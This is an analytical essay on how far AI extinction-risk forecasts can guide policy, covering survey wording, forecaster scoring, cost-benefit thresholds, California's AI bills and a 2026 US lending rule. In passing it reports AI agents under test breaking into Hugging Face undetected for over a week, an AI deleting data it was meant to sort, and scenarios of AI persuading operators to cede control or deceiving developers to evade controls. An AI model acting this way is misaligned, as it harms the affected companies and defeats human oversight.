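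AI Impacts published the results of the 2024 survey in September 2026, when they were more than 18 months old. The respondents did not know about the attack on Hugging Face, and opinion may have shifted since. In the survey, 34 per cent of researchers said slower development would make them most optimistic, and the same share said faster development would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The surveys asked different questions, so they don't show how many people changed their minds.

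The questions about catastrophe differ too. In late spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked about an AI catastrophe that killed at least 10 per cent of the world's population, as Insider.gr's *Bloomberg* reports. A disaster that killed a billion people would count under that question but not under the tournament's question about extinction. If AI permanently took power from people without killing them, that would count only in AI Impacts' survey. The same person could therefore give quite different probabilities in answer to the three questions without being inconsistent.

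### Who answers, and how the question is put

Nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 did not reply. If we assume nothing about their views, the share of all invited researchers who would give a probability of at least 10 per cent could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. Those are the extremes, and the organisers of the 2023 round found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. But this comparison can use only characteristics the organisers know for everyone they invited, and they don't know how worried the people who didn't reply are.

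Estimates can depend heavily on who chooses to take part. The audience at a Harvard event on existential risk answered a version of AI Impacts' question before the event began, and the median was between 40 and 60 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggests that the audience's self-selection is one likely reason for this result, along with changes to the wording and two more years of AI progress. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. One put the chance of extinction at about half, and another at no less than 10 per cent, a figure he considers absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade admits its sample isn't representative, because it used its own contacts and those who agreed were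 mostly people with something to say.

The tournament had the same selection problem. About 42 per cent of its experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9 per cent of its superforecasters. The movement has increasingly treated AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The experts were also much more likely to drop out (51 per cent, compared with 19 per cent of superforecasters), so those who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

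Narayanan and Kapoor think selection inflates the estimates. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, which gives them reason to think the change could be terrible. Selection could also lower the estimates, because a person who expected AI to kill everyone might refuse to work on it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented in AI Impacts' sample, because those companies now publish less.

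Wording matters even more, at least for the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2 per cent. In a follow-up, it gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. As titotal observes, at least one of these answers must be wrong by many orders of magnitude. The follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so it can't show which mattered more.

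Question wording can affect experts' estimates too, though an employee of the institute argued, plausibly, that it would affect them less because most had settled views before they entered the tournament. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked about the automation of every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain as a considered opinion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also objects to the framing of AI Impacts' extinction question.

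Ignorance can also raise an estimate. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, wanting to be humble, gives a 5 per cent chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his is about 700 times too high. Other habits, such as assuming that the future will resemble the present, lower estimates.

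### Three routes to a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. One is induction from past cases, which they reject for AI extinction because there is no suitable reference class.

Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives himself exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect on a particular night, because he has worked out that the man is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel and doesn't know which one holds it. Astronomers similarly use physical theory to estimate asteroid risks. For AI, some forecasters have assumed that a machine as capable as a person would need about as many computations as a human brain, and estimated when computers will be able to perform that many. The assumption is weak, and even if it were right, it would not show whether people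 could control the machine.

That leaves subjective probability, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". The tournament's participants explained their reasoning at length but used few quantitative models, especially of what would happen after someone built a powerful AI. Some imagined an AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, while others imagined one that sought resources in space and left people alone.

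Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past success isn't enough reason to trust a probability the forecaster can't explain, because skill on one kind of question may not carry over to another. If someone with an excellent record on elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, nobody should start preparing. They add that rare events provide too few outcomes to grade forecasters on, and that nobody can wait until 2100 for the results. They object to using extinction probabilities to make policy, but they would like more forecasts of AI's performance and its economic effects.

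Defenders of these forecasts reply that everyone who discusses the future makes them, and that a number is at least clearer than "unlikely" or "a serious risk". It is clearer to the person who gives it, but less so to the audience, because people disagree about which numbers are low. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor would use the word for someone whose estimate was about a thousandth of that.

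Defenders also point to forecasts of events that had no obvious precedent. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the combined probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 was 34 per cent in mid-December 2021 and 70 per cent by 11 February 2022, while commentators were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. But forecasters could watch troops gather at the border, and wars between neighbouring states are common enough to give some guide to how likely another one is.

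Uncertainty applies to everyone's conclusions about existential risk, including those of Narayanan and Kapoor. They say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, which is also a judgement about probability with no reference class or established theory behind it. Someone who insists that the risk is below 1 in a million needs evidence as much as someone who insists that it is 50 per cent. Their argument about expert estimates is a strong reason not to treat 3 per cent as a measurement, but it doesn't justify replacing that figure with zero.

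### Whether a track record can expose exaggeration

The claim about rare events can be tested with arithmetic. Forecasting sites grade predictions with scoring rules. Under the logarithmic score, someone who assigns probability *p* to an event scores ln *p* if it happens and ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. The best possible score is zero.

Under a logarithmic scoring rule, if an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores −0.01 and one who gave it a 1 in a million chance scores almost exactly zero, so exaggerating the risk lowers the score very little. If the event does happen, they score −4.6 and −13.8. A forecaster who had said zero would score minus infinity, and no later forecasts could make up for it.

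Narayanan and Kapoor are only partly right to infer that forecasters who are unsure do best to report the high end of their range. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent will maximise her expected score by reporting the average, 0.505 per cent. In ratio terms, that is much closer to the high end, but it is also the probability she should use for a bet, so she isn't exaggerating to improve her score.

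Narayanan and Kapoor's main example has two forecasters, F and G, who answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. F knows every true probability and reports it. G knows them too but never reports a probability below 1 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the two would have to answer about 100 million questions for F to have a 95 per cent chance of being ahead on the logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which squares the difference between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "simply empirically undetectable".

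Those figures assume that F and G answer different questions, so F could score worse than G just because its questions were less predictable. If they answer the same questions, most of that luck cancels out, as it does in a paired lending test. F and G give identical forecasts on 99 questions in 100, so only the remaining questions can show a difference between them.

The calculation for shared questions is plain arithmetic and not a published result. Write ε for G's floor of 0.01. F's average advantage per question is

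∫₀^ε [*p* ln(*p*/ε) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − ε))] d*p* ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

and the variance of the difference between their scores is

∫₀^ε *p* [ln(*p*/ε)]² d*p* ≈ ε²/4 = 0.000025

For F to be ahead with 95 per cent probability, the average advantage has to be 1.645 times its standard error. The number of questions needed is therefore

*N* = 1.645² × (ε²/4) ÷ (ε²/4)² = 1.645² × 4 ÷ ε² ≈ 108,000

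If every event asked about had a true probability under 1 per cent, about 1,100 questions would be enough. These figures rely on a bell-curve approximation, which is rough here because only five or six of the rare events would happen. Counting the possible outcomes more exactly raises the totals to about 140,000 and 1,400. With the Brier score, the approximation gives about 81,000 shared questions instead of a trillion.

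Gross exaggeration is easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1 per cent chance to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is 1 in a million. Almost certainly, none will happen. If 1 per cent had been right, there would have been only a 5 per cent chance of none happening (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A large forecasting site could run this test by asking all its forecasters the same long list of questions about unlikely events.

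Real forecasters would be even harder to tell apart than F and G, who both know the truth about everything and differ only below 1 per cent. The 2022 tournament had 172 questions. The arithmetic also does not answer the reference-class objection, because a person could be perfectly calibrated on 1,400 unlikely bank failures, resignations and earthquakes and still have no idea how likely AI is to cause extinction.

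### The record on AI progress

By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. Four of these were closer to the subject, as they were about AI progress. Three were about AI systems' scores on standard tests of mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading (QuALITY). The fourth was about a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

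| What happened | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This does not show that the experts' 3 per cent estimate for extinction is nearer the truth than the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, because the experts also expected faster change in other fields, where it made them less accurate. For example, they predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

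The institute also found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risk. This weakens both the case for the experts' number and Narayanan and Kapoor's advice that anyone who must use these estimates should prefer the superforecasters'. That advice relied on earlier research in which trained forecasters did better than specialists. Individually, neither the experts nor the superforecasters beat a simple rule that extended existing trends.

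The benchmark record is also of limited help for a more basic reason. Like a capability evaluation, it is evidence about whether powerful AI is possible, but hardly about whether such an AI would cause a catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40 per cent chance of powerful AI this century and a 1 per cent chance that it would then cause extinction. Her overall estimate of the extinction risk is 0.4 per cent, close to the superforecasters' median. If rapid progress convinces her that powerful AI is certain, her estimate rises only to 1 per cent. To reach the experts' 3 per cent, she would also have to think such an AI more likely to cause extinction, and a mathematics test score is poor evidence of that. Fast progress might make powerful AI a little more dangerous, because it leaves less time to develop safeguards, but nobody has a record of predicting how much.

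AI progress also seems to have surprised the researchers surveyed. In AI Impacts' surveys, the year by which researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. If researchers had been using the evidence well, their forecasts should have been about as likely to move later as earlier. The respondents changed from survey to survey, so this isn't a clean test, but three moves in the same direction suggest that researchers adjusted too slowly. A reader could reasonably expect AI to reach a given ability sooner than researchers forecast, but would need a reason to think that researchers make the same mistake about extinction before correcting those forecasts in the same way.

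### Locating the disagreement

The spread of the answers is more informative than any single figure. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 26 per cent of respondents gave at least a 25 per cent chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and about half gave less than 10 per cent. This shows no consensus among AI researchers that the danger is negligible or that doom is likely. Nor does it show that the danger is most researchers' main concern. Portfolio cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since a person can take a 10 per cent chance seriously and still worry more about deepfakes.

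Forecasts about AI vary both because each forecaster is uncertain and because forecasters disagree with one another. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel to each source. Reporting only the median hides both. In the 2022 tournament, the longer discussion didn't settle the disagreement, but it helped to show where forecasters differed. A follow-up study traced much of the dispute over AI to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. A larger survey would reproduce these differences without resolving them.

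Forecasters can also say in advance what would change their minds, which makes it possible to check their estimates for consistency without waiting until 2100. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that blacks out the United States for a day at 1 in 100. She adds that such an attack would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 1 in 1,000. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1 in 100 chance of the attack multiplied by a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe after it implies an overall chance of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times her stated figure.

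A worried forecaster faces the same discipline. If she gives catastrophe 10 per cent, expects the blackout with 80 per cent probability by 2030, and would move to 11 per cent if it happened, then she must move to 6 per cent if it doesn't:

0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 6 = 10

If there has been no blackout by 2030 and she still says 10 per cent, she should explain why. The tournament's next set of questions also resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent.

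## How much evidence should be required before acting

Two people who agree on the chance of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about whether a government should act, because they may differ on how strong the evidence needs to be. Courts set different standards of proof for different kinds of case. On the same evidence, a judge who thinks it 80 per cent likely that a lender cheated a customer would normally find for the customer in a civil case, but should acquit the lender in a criminal trial. The criminal standard is higher because a wrongful conviction is worse than a wrongful award of damages.

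### A threshold for acting

One way to set the standard is to compare what a measure costs with what it can be expected to save. A measure against a possible disaster is worth taking if

probability × loss × share of risk removed > cost

Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The threshold is

$1 billion ÷ ($1 trillion × 0.1) = 1 per cent

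If the chance of the disaster is above 1 per cent, the rule is worth its cost.

Under the same formula, acting on lending can require much more confidence, because the losses are smaller. The mortgage price gap that Bartlett and colleagues found cost Black and Latino borrowers over $450 million a year. A measure that cost $100 million a year and closed a quarter of that gap would save them about $112 million, so it would pass only if the gap was at least 89 per cent likely to be unjustified. But the formula counts only money and leaves out whether anyone was wronged, which matters in law. A bank that charges Black customers more because of their race can't defend itself by showing that stopping would cost more than the customers lose.

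The share of risk removed is often the hardest number to estimate, and it can be negative. A licensing system might keep powerful models away from terrorists, but it might also leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose failures would spread widely. If the $1 billion rule has a 60 per cent chance of removing a tenth of the risk and a 40 per cent chance of adding a tenth, it removes 2 per cent on average, and the probability of disaster needed to justify it rises from 1 to 5 per cent. At even odds, the rule would remove no risk on average, so no probability of disaster would be high enough. More evidence that a disaster is coming therefore can't justify a measure without some reason to think the measure would work.

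Very large losses create the opposite problem. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, the extinction of 8 billion people is a loss of $80 quadrillion, and spending $1 billion to remove a tenth of the risk is justified even if the probability of extinction is only 1 in 8 million. Almost any extinction scenario could meet that threshold. Counting the people who would have lived later lowers it further, and if the loss is infinite, any measure with the slightest chance of helping is justified, including measures that contradict each other.

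In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit sums for catastrophic AI risk partly for these reasons. They add that nobody can reliably price the benefits a country gives up when it restricts AI. These are serious objections to using the formula to make decisions, but it is still useful for finding out which disagreements matter. In the 2022 tournament, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38 per cent among superforecasters and 3 per cent among AI experts. Both figures are far above the $1 billion measure's threshold of 1 in 8 million, so the two groups have no reason to disagree about that measure if they accept its other numbers. They would disagree about a measure that cost $100 trillion, nearly the world's annual output, because its threshold of 1.25 per cent falls between their estimates.

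### Acting now or learning first

Governments can act early or wait for better evidence, a choice the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as an "evidence dilemma". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier edition on the risks of both options. Early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared, or make it impossible to reduce the risk if AI abilities suddenly leap ahead.

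Suppose a government is considering the $1 billion rule and thinks the chance of the $1 trillion disaster is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 0.1 per cent. The average is 1.05 per cent, just over the threshold, so acting at once has an expected net benefit of $50 million. If a study could first show which figure is right, the government would act only if the chance was 2 per cent, where the net benefit is $1 billion, and would otherwise keep its money. The study would not reduce the risk by itself, but it would raise the expected net benefit to $500 million, so it would be worth up to $450 million.

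This assumes that the delay does no harm. If starting late makes the measure less protective, the advantage of waiting shrinks, and it disappears once 45 per cent of the protection is lost. People who want to wait usually expect research to be informative and delay to do little harm, while those who want to act expect the research to be inconclusive or to finish too late to matter.

Asteroid YR4 was a good case for waiting. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor use it as an example of a speculative risk, one where the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. They say the same of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous damage by pursuing goals that people didn't intend. They may be right that research can reduce the uncertainty,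 but AI systems, unlike asteroids, can become more capable while researchers study them. Two models released in 2026 solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking simulation, although the institute had expected no model released that year to do so.

### Reasons that sceptics can examine

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict what people do. They appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a forecast has to be able to explain it to the public, so it needs the forecaster's reasons as well as the odds. Their main example is a ban on releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The ban would burden companies and researchers who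 use such models because of a risk they may have good reason to doubt.

This argument holds whether the risk is high or low, because people who lose a freedom are owed reasons even if the danger turns out to be real. It applies much less to measures that restrict nobody, such as funding research into defences. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that people with very different values can accept, and that do no harm if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Their examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and duties to report incidents.

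The law professor Matthew Tokson replied to them directly in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), objecting that their principle would invalidate a large share of existing law if taken seriously. Governments already regulate to reduce the risks of climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without being able to calculate those risks exactly. This is a strong objection to demanding precise probabilities but a weaker one to demanding reasons, since a sceptic about pandemics can examine the records of past ones.

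Tokson accepts that AI is more uncertain than those other fields, but thinks history offers some guide to each step of an extinction scenario. He notes that computers already beat people at chess and Go, that an AI system meant to sort data deleted it instead, and that invasive animals have driven native species to extinction, as people have. The first two examples are good reasons to take their steps seriously, but invasive species are a poor guide to software that people design, train and test. Tokson would estimate the probability of each step and multiply the three, but each estimate would be a guess, so the result would be too.

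The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face only partly matches what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their Knight essay. They expected that a system willing to break rules to reach its goal would show this while the stakes were still low, and that its owners would immediately shut it down and redesign it. The agents did misbehave during a test and did little visible damage, but OpenAI took more than a week to discover the break-in. Sceptics can now examine an investigation of AI agents attacking a real company, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's own standard, rules on how developers run such tests have become easier to justify. The incident is much weaker support for a ban on open models, because the agents ran on OpenAI's own computers.

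### Choosing by the worst case

Tokson himself argues for precaution. When nobody can estimate the probabilities and one possible outcome is catastrophic, he argues, policymakers should follow a "maximin" strategy and choose the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

| | If the technology is safe | If the technology is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **No restrictions** | Gain of 100 | Loss of 1,000 |
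| **Restrictions** | Gain of 80 | Loss of 900 |

The worst outcome is a loss of 1,000 without restrictions and 900 with them, so maximin favours restrictions. Maximin is attractive for AI policy because it doesn't need the probability that forecasters have been unable to agree on. Caution also makes more sense when a mistake is irreversible, because nobody can correct the policy after an extinction.

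But maximin would favour restrictions in this example even if the chance of danger were 1 in a billion, and society would then almost certainly give up 20 for nothing. Comparing expected values would favour them only if the chance were above about 17 per cent. Tokson avoids the absurd result by reserving maximin for a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe. That is sensible, but someone must then judge whether the risk is trivial, so the dispute about probability returns. Tokson relies on a survey in which, he writes, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more. But answers depend on the wording, and the median answer to the version of AI Impacts' 2023 question discussed earlier was 5 per cent.

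Restrictions can have a worst case too. If they concentrated AI in a few companies, and a failure there could cause a loss of 1,100, the maximin choice would be no restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor fear something like this from nonproliferation, their term for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI. Maximin is therefore a clear guide only when the precaution can't plausibly cause a catastrophe of its own. A requirement to write down how to shut a model off comes close to that, but a worldwide licensing system does not.

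### The risk that AI adds

Evidence can be credible but of little use to a government if it doesn't indicate what a policy would change. Bhutta and colleagues measured the racial gap in mortgage denials precisely, but a regulator could not tell from their results what lenders should change.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers focus on an AI model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to what people could already do with older technology such as search engines. Suppose that 6 in 1,000 novices who tried to make a dangerous virus would succeed with the internet alone, and 9 in 1,000 would succeed if they also had an AI model. Banning the model would then prevent at most 3 of every 9 successes, or a third of the risk. Checks on companies that sell biological materials might prevent more, since they would also stop people who don't use AI. The randomised trial with 153 novices was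 designed to measure this kind of difference between people with and without AI.

The idea of marginal risk is less helpful for loss of control. A search engine can't break out of a test and attack another company, so nearly all of that risk is marginal, and comparing AI with search engines doesn't make it any easier to estimate. Waiting until the marginal risk is clear is also dangerous. Casper and colleagues quote Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who wants regulators to depart from existing rules only once they understand the marginal risks. Casper and colleagues point out that any forecast of future marginal risk will be somewhat speculative. A regulator who insisted on certainty would therefore have to wait until the risk had arrived.

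Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with other industries as evidence, alongside harm that has already happened. They argue that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. That prediction rests on well-tested physics, which predictions about AI lack, so the example is less persuasive. Their examples from AI companies are more relevant. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it had added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The company acted on test results, before anyone had used the model to make a weapon.

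### Laws that produce evidence

How much evidence a law needs also depends on what the law requires. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding of a risk can be a legitimate reason to postpone a ban. But they see it as a reason to adopt process regulation, because governments learn about the risk by requiring developers to test, document or report.

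Casper and colleagues' position is closer to their opponents' than the tone of the debate suggests. They criticise *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, but the article asks for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policies. Casper and colleagues think its proposals are too vague and could help companies delay regulation. They compare calls for a high standard of evidence with the testimony of a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They also report that five of the 17 researchers had company ties that the article did not disclose. These points are reasons to check the article's argument carefully, but not to think it wrong.

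Casper and colleagues' best argument is that companies may have an incentive not to investigate their risks unless the law requires it. An engineer who describes a danger in an email creates a document that a court may later use against the company, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about what they write down. Without a legal duty to investigate, the most thorough company may expose itself to the most liability. Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures, including registering large models, reporting incidents, paying for independent risk assessments and letting courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors'. By their count, as of February 2025 the European Union had adopted nearly all of these at least in part, while the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

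The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act is a precedent for requiring disclosure without forbidding or requiring any loan. Lenders' reports under the act eventually made the studies of Boston and of nine million applications possible. But the reports did not include credit scores, an important variable, until 43 years after the act passed, and the delay harmed borrowers. A similar delay could do far more harm if the missing variable concerned an AI catastrophe.

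Casper and colleagues say that a registration rule would at worst create some unnecessary paperwork, which they call practically negligible. That may be true of one form, but 15 duties would be a bigger burden, and the reports are of little use unless someone competent reads them. Another objection is that disclosure leads to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of gathering evidence. The reply seems right, although a company could reasonably worry that officials would misread what it reports.

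### California's two bills

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, and barred them from releasing it if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable mass casualties or similar harm. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed the bill, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm from advanced models (quoted in Casper and colleagues). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but wanted any approach to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He also objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

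Newsom then commissioned the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which came out in June 2025. It endorsed no bill but argued for transparency, independent evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful events. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which follows much of that approach. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, but it does not let the state block a release because the model is too risky.

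SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even though Newsom had criticised SB 1047 for relying on model size. Keeping it makes sense if the required accuracy depends on the consequences of a mistake. A badly drawn threshold could have kept a harmless model off the market under SB 1047, but under SB 53 it leads to an unnecessary report.

Even a disclosure law must set a threshold of harm for reporting. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might not qualify in that category, though a separate category covers some models that deceive their developers to get around controls. A law that excluded precursors like the Hugging Face attack would miss some of the best evidence about how a catastrophe could begin.

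### The 2026 lending rule

People also dispute the standard of proof for harms they can already count. Until July 2026, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, included an "effects test" for disparate impact. The National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers, quotes the old commentary in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). Under that commentary, a lender could justify a practice that burdened one group more only if the practice met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

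Suppose a company refuses personal loans to anyone with less than $5,000 in savings, and this excludes Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants. Under the old test, borrowers could begin their case with that difference. The company might reply that savings predict repayment, and the borrowers might then show that a $2,000 minimum would predict it equally well. Under the new regulation, borrowers have to show that the company intended the minimum as a stand-in for race. Loan files that would have decided the case under the old test might contain no evidence of the company's intentions.

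The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives its reasons in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026). The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws on employment, age discrimination and housing, but it examined each law separately for wording about effects. The bureau finds no such wording in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race and other traits. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original regulation, had relied solely on the law's legislative history, including a 1976 Senate report that left courts and agencies free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The bureau also cites an April 2025 presidential order to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Law360's *What CFPB Disparate Impact Proposal Means For Lenders* (2025) describes a further concern, that lenders afraid of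 such claims might discriminate openly to even out their results.

NCLC replies that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" approvingly in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. The Senate report named *Griggs* as a guide to applying the Act, and Congress has amended the Act several times since without removing the effects test. Both sides have a serious argument. They disagree about whether an unjustified gap is enough to violate the Act, so measuring approval rates could not settle the dispute.

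The rule also makes it harder to challenge lenders who put people off applying. The old regulation covered "acts or practices" that might discourage a reasonable person, such as sending Black customers to a different office. The new one covers only statements and images, and only if the lender knows or should know that they would lead a reasonable person to expect worse treatment because of a protected trait. People who are put off applying are the hardest to find in lending data. The rule also stops for-profit lenders from using race or sex to decide who qualifies for special programmes that extend credit to disadvantaged groups.

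The bureau made these changes without estimating the size of their effects. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's auditor, notes that the bureau expected lower compliance costs and less legal exposure for lenders but said it lacked the data to quantify either. The bureau acknowledged that some consumers might face weaker legal protection or greater barriers to credit. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (according to Husch Blackwell), and adopted the rule as proposed.

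A defender of the bureau's decision can say that an agency must follow the statute whatever the consequences, so the bureau did not need to forecast them. That is a good answer if the bureau has read the law correctly. It also means the decision to lower protection for borrowers had to meet a legal standard but not an empirical one, while opponents of AI regulation often ask for measured harm before the government adds a rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's principle could justify that asymmetry, because removing a rule restores a freedom to lenders. Someone who thinks borrowers have a right to equal access to credit would put the burden of proof on the bureau instead.

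No court has ruled on whether the change is lawful, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate-impact claims. Since the Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the bureau will have to persuade them that its interpretation is correct.

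## Whether measurable harms crowd out unmeasured ones

In September 2025 California adopted SB 53, a law about AI catastrophes that have never happened. Ten months later the federal government withdrew a regulation that let borrowers challenge unintended gaps in lending, which can be measured from lenders' files. Legal protection therefore doesn't always go to the harms that are easiest to measure. Many people still suspect that one kind of AI harm draws attention away from the other, but they disagree about which one is neglected.

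Casper and colleagues argue that policymakers who rely on existing evidence will systematically neglect harms that are hard to measure or have no precedent, including catastrophic risks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about developers and the researchers who write tests for AI models. They say the dominance of tests for false statements, bias and unreliability "crowds out the evaluation of other critical risk factors".

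Others think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, object that such talk also redirects money, and are concerned mainly with its effect on funders and politicians. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a UK House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation, though it accepted that nobody could rule a catastrophe out.

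Both camps say the harms they care about are the ones that are hard to measure. Müller and Spielkamp call present harms "harder-to-quantify", because a forecaster can multiply a guessed probability by billions of lives but cannot put a number on a person's dignity. Casper and colleagues give subtle bias as one example of a harm that researchers neglect. Developers can easily train a language model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may still associate that group with worse qualities in ways that are hard to detect.

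People can also argue against either concern by demanding evidence. Opponents of California's earlier bill, SB 1047, said there was little scientific evidence that AI would cause mass casualties. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, saying much the same about discrimination: "There really hasn't been massive evidence of issues in AI discrimination."

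### Data, victims and claimants

Researchers might focus on harms they can measure because they need data to study. After American lenders began to report applicants' race, economists could study millions of mortgage decisions, but they had no similar records of AI catastrophes. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing models, play a similar part in AI research. Casper and colleagues argue that benchmarks influence what researchers work on, since a team can show that its model scores higher than last month's but cannot show that it has made a catastrophe less likely. A higher score may not mean less harm either, because a review they cite found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capability.

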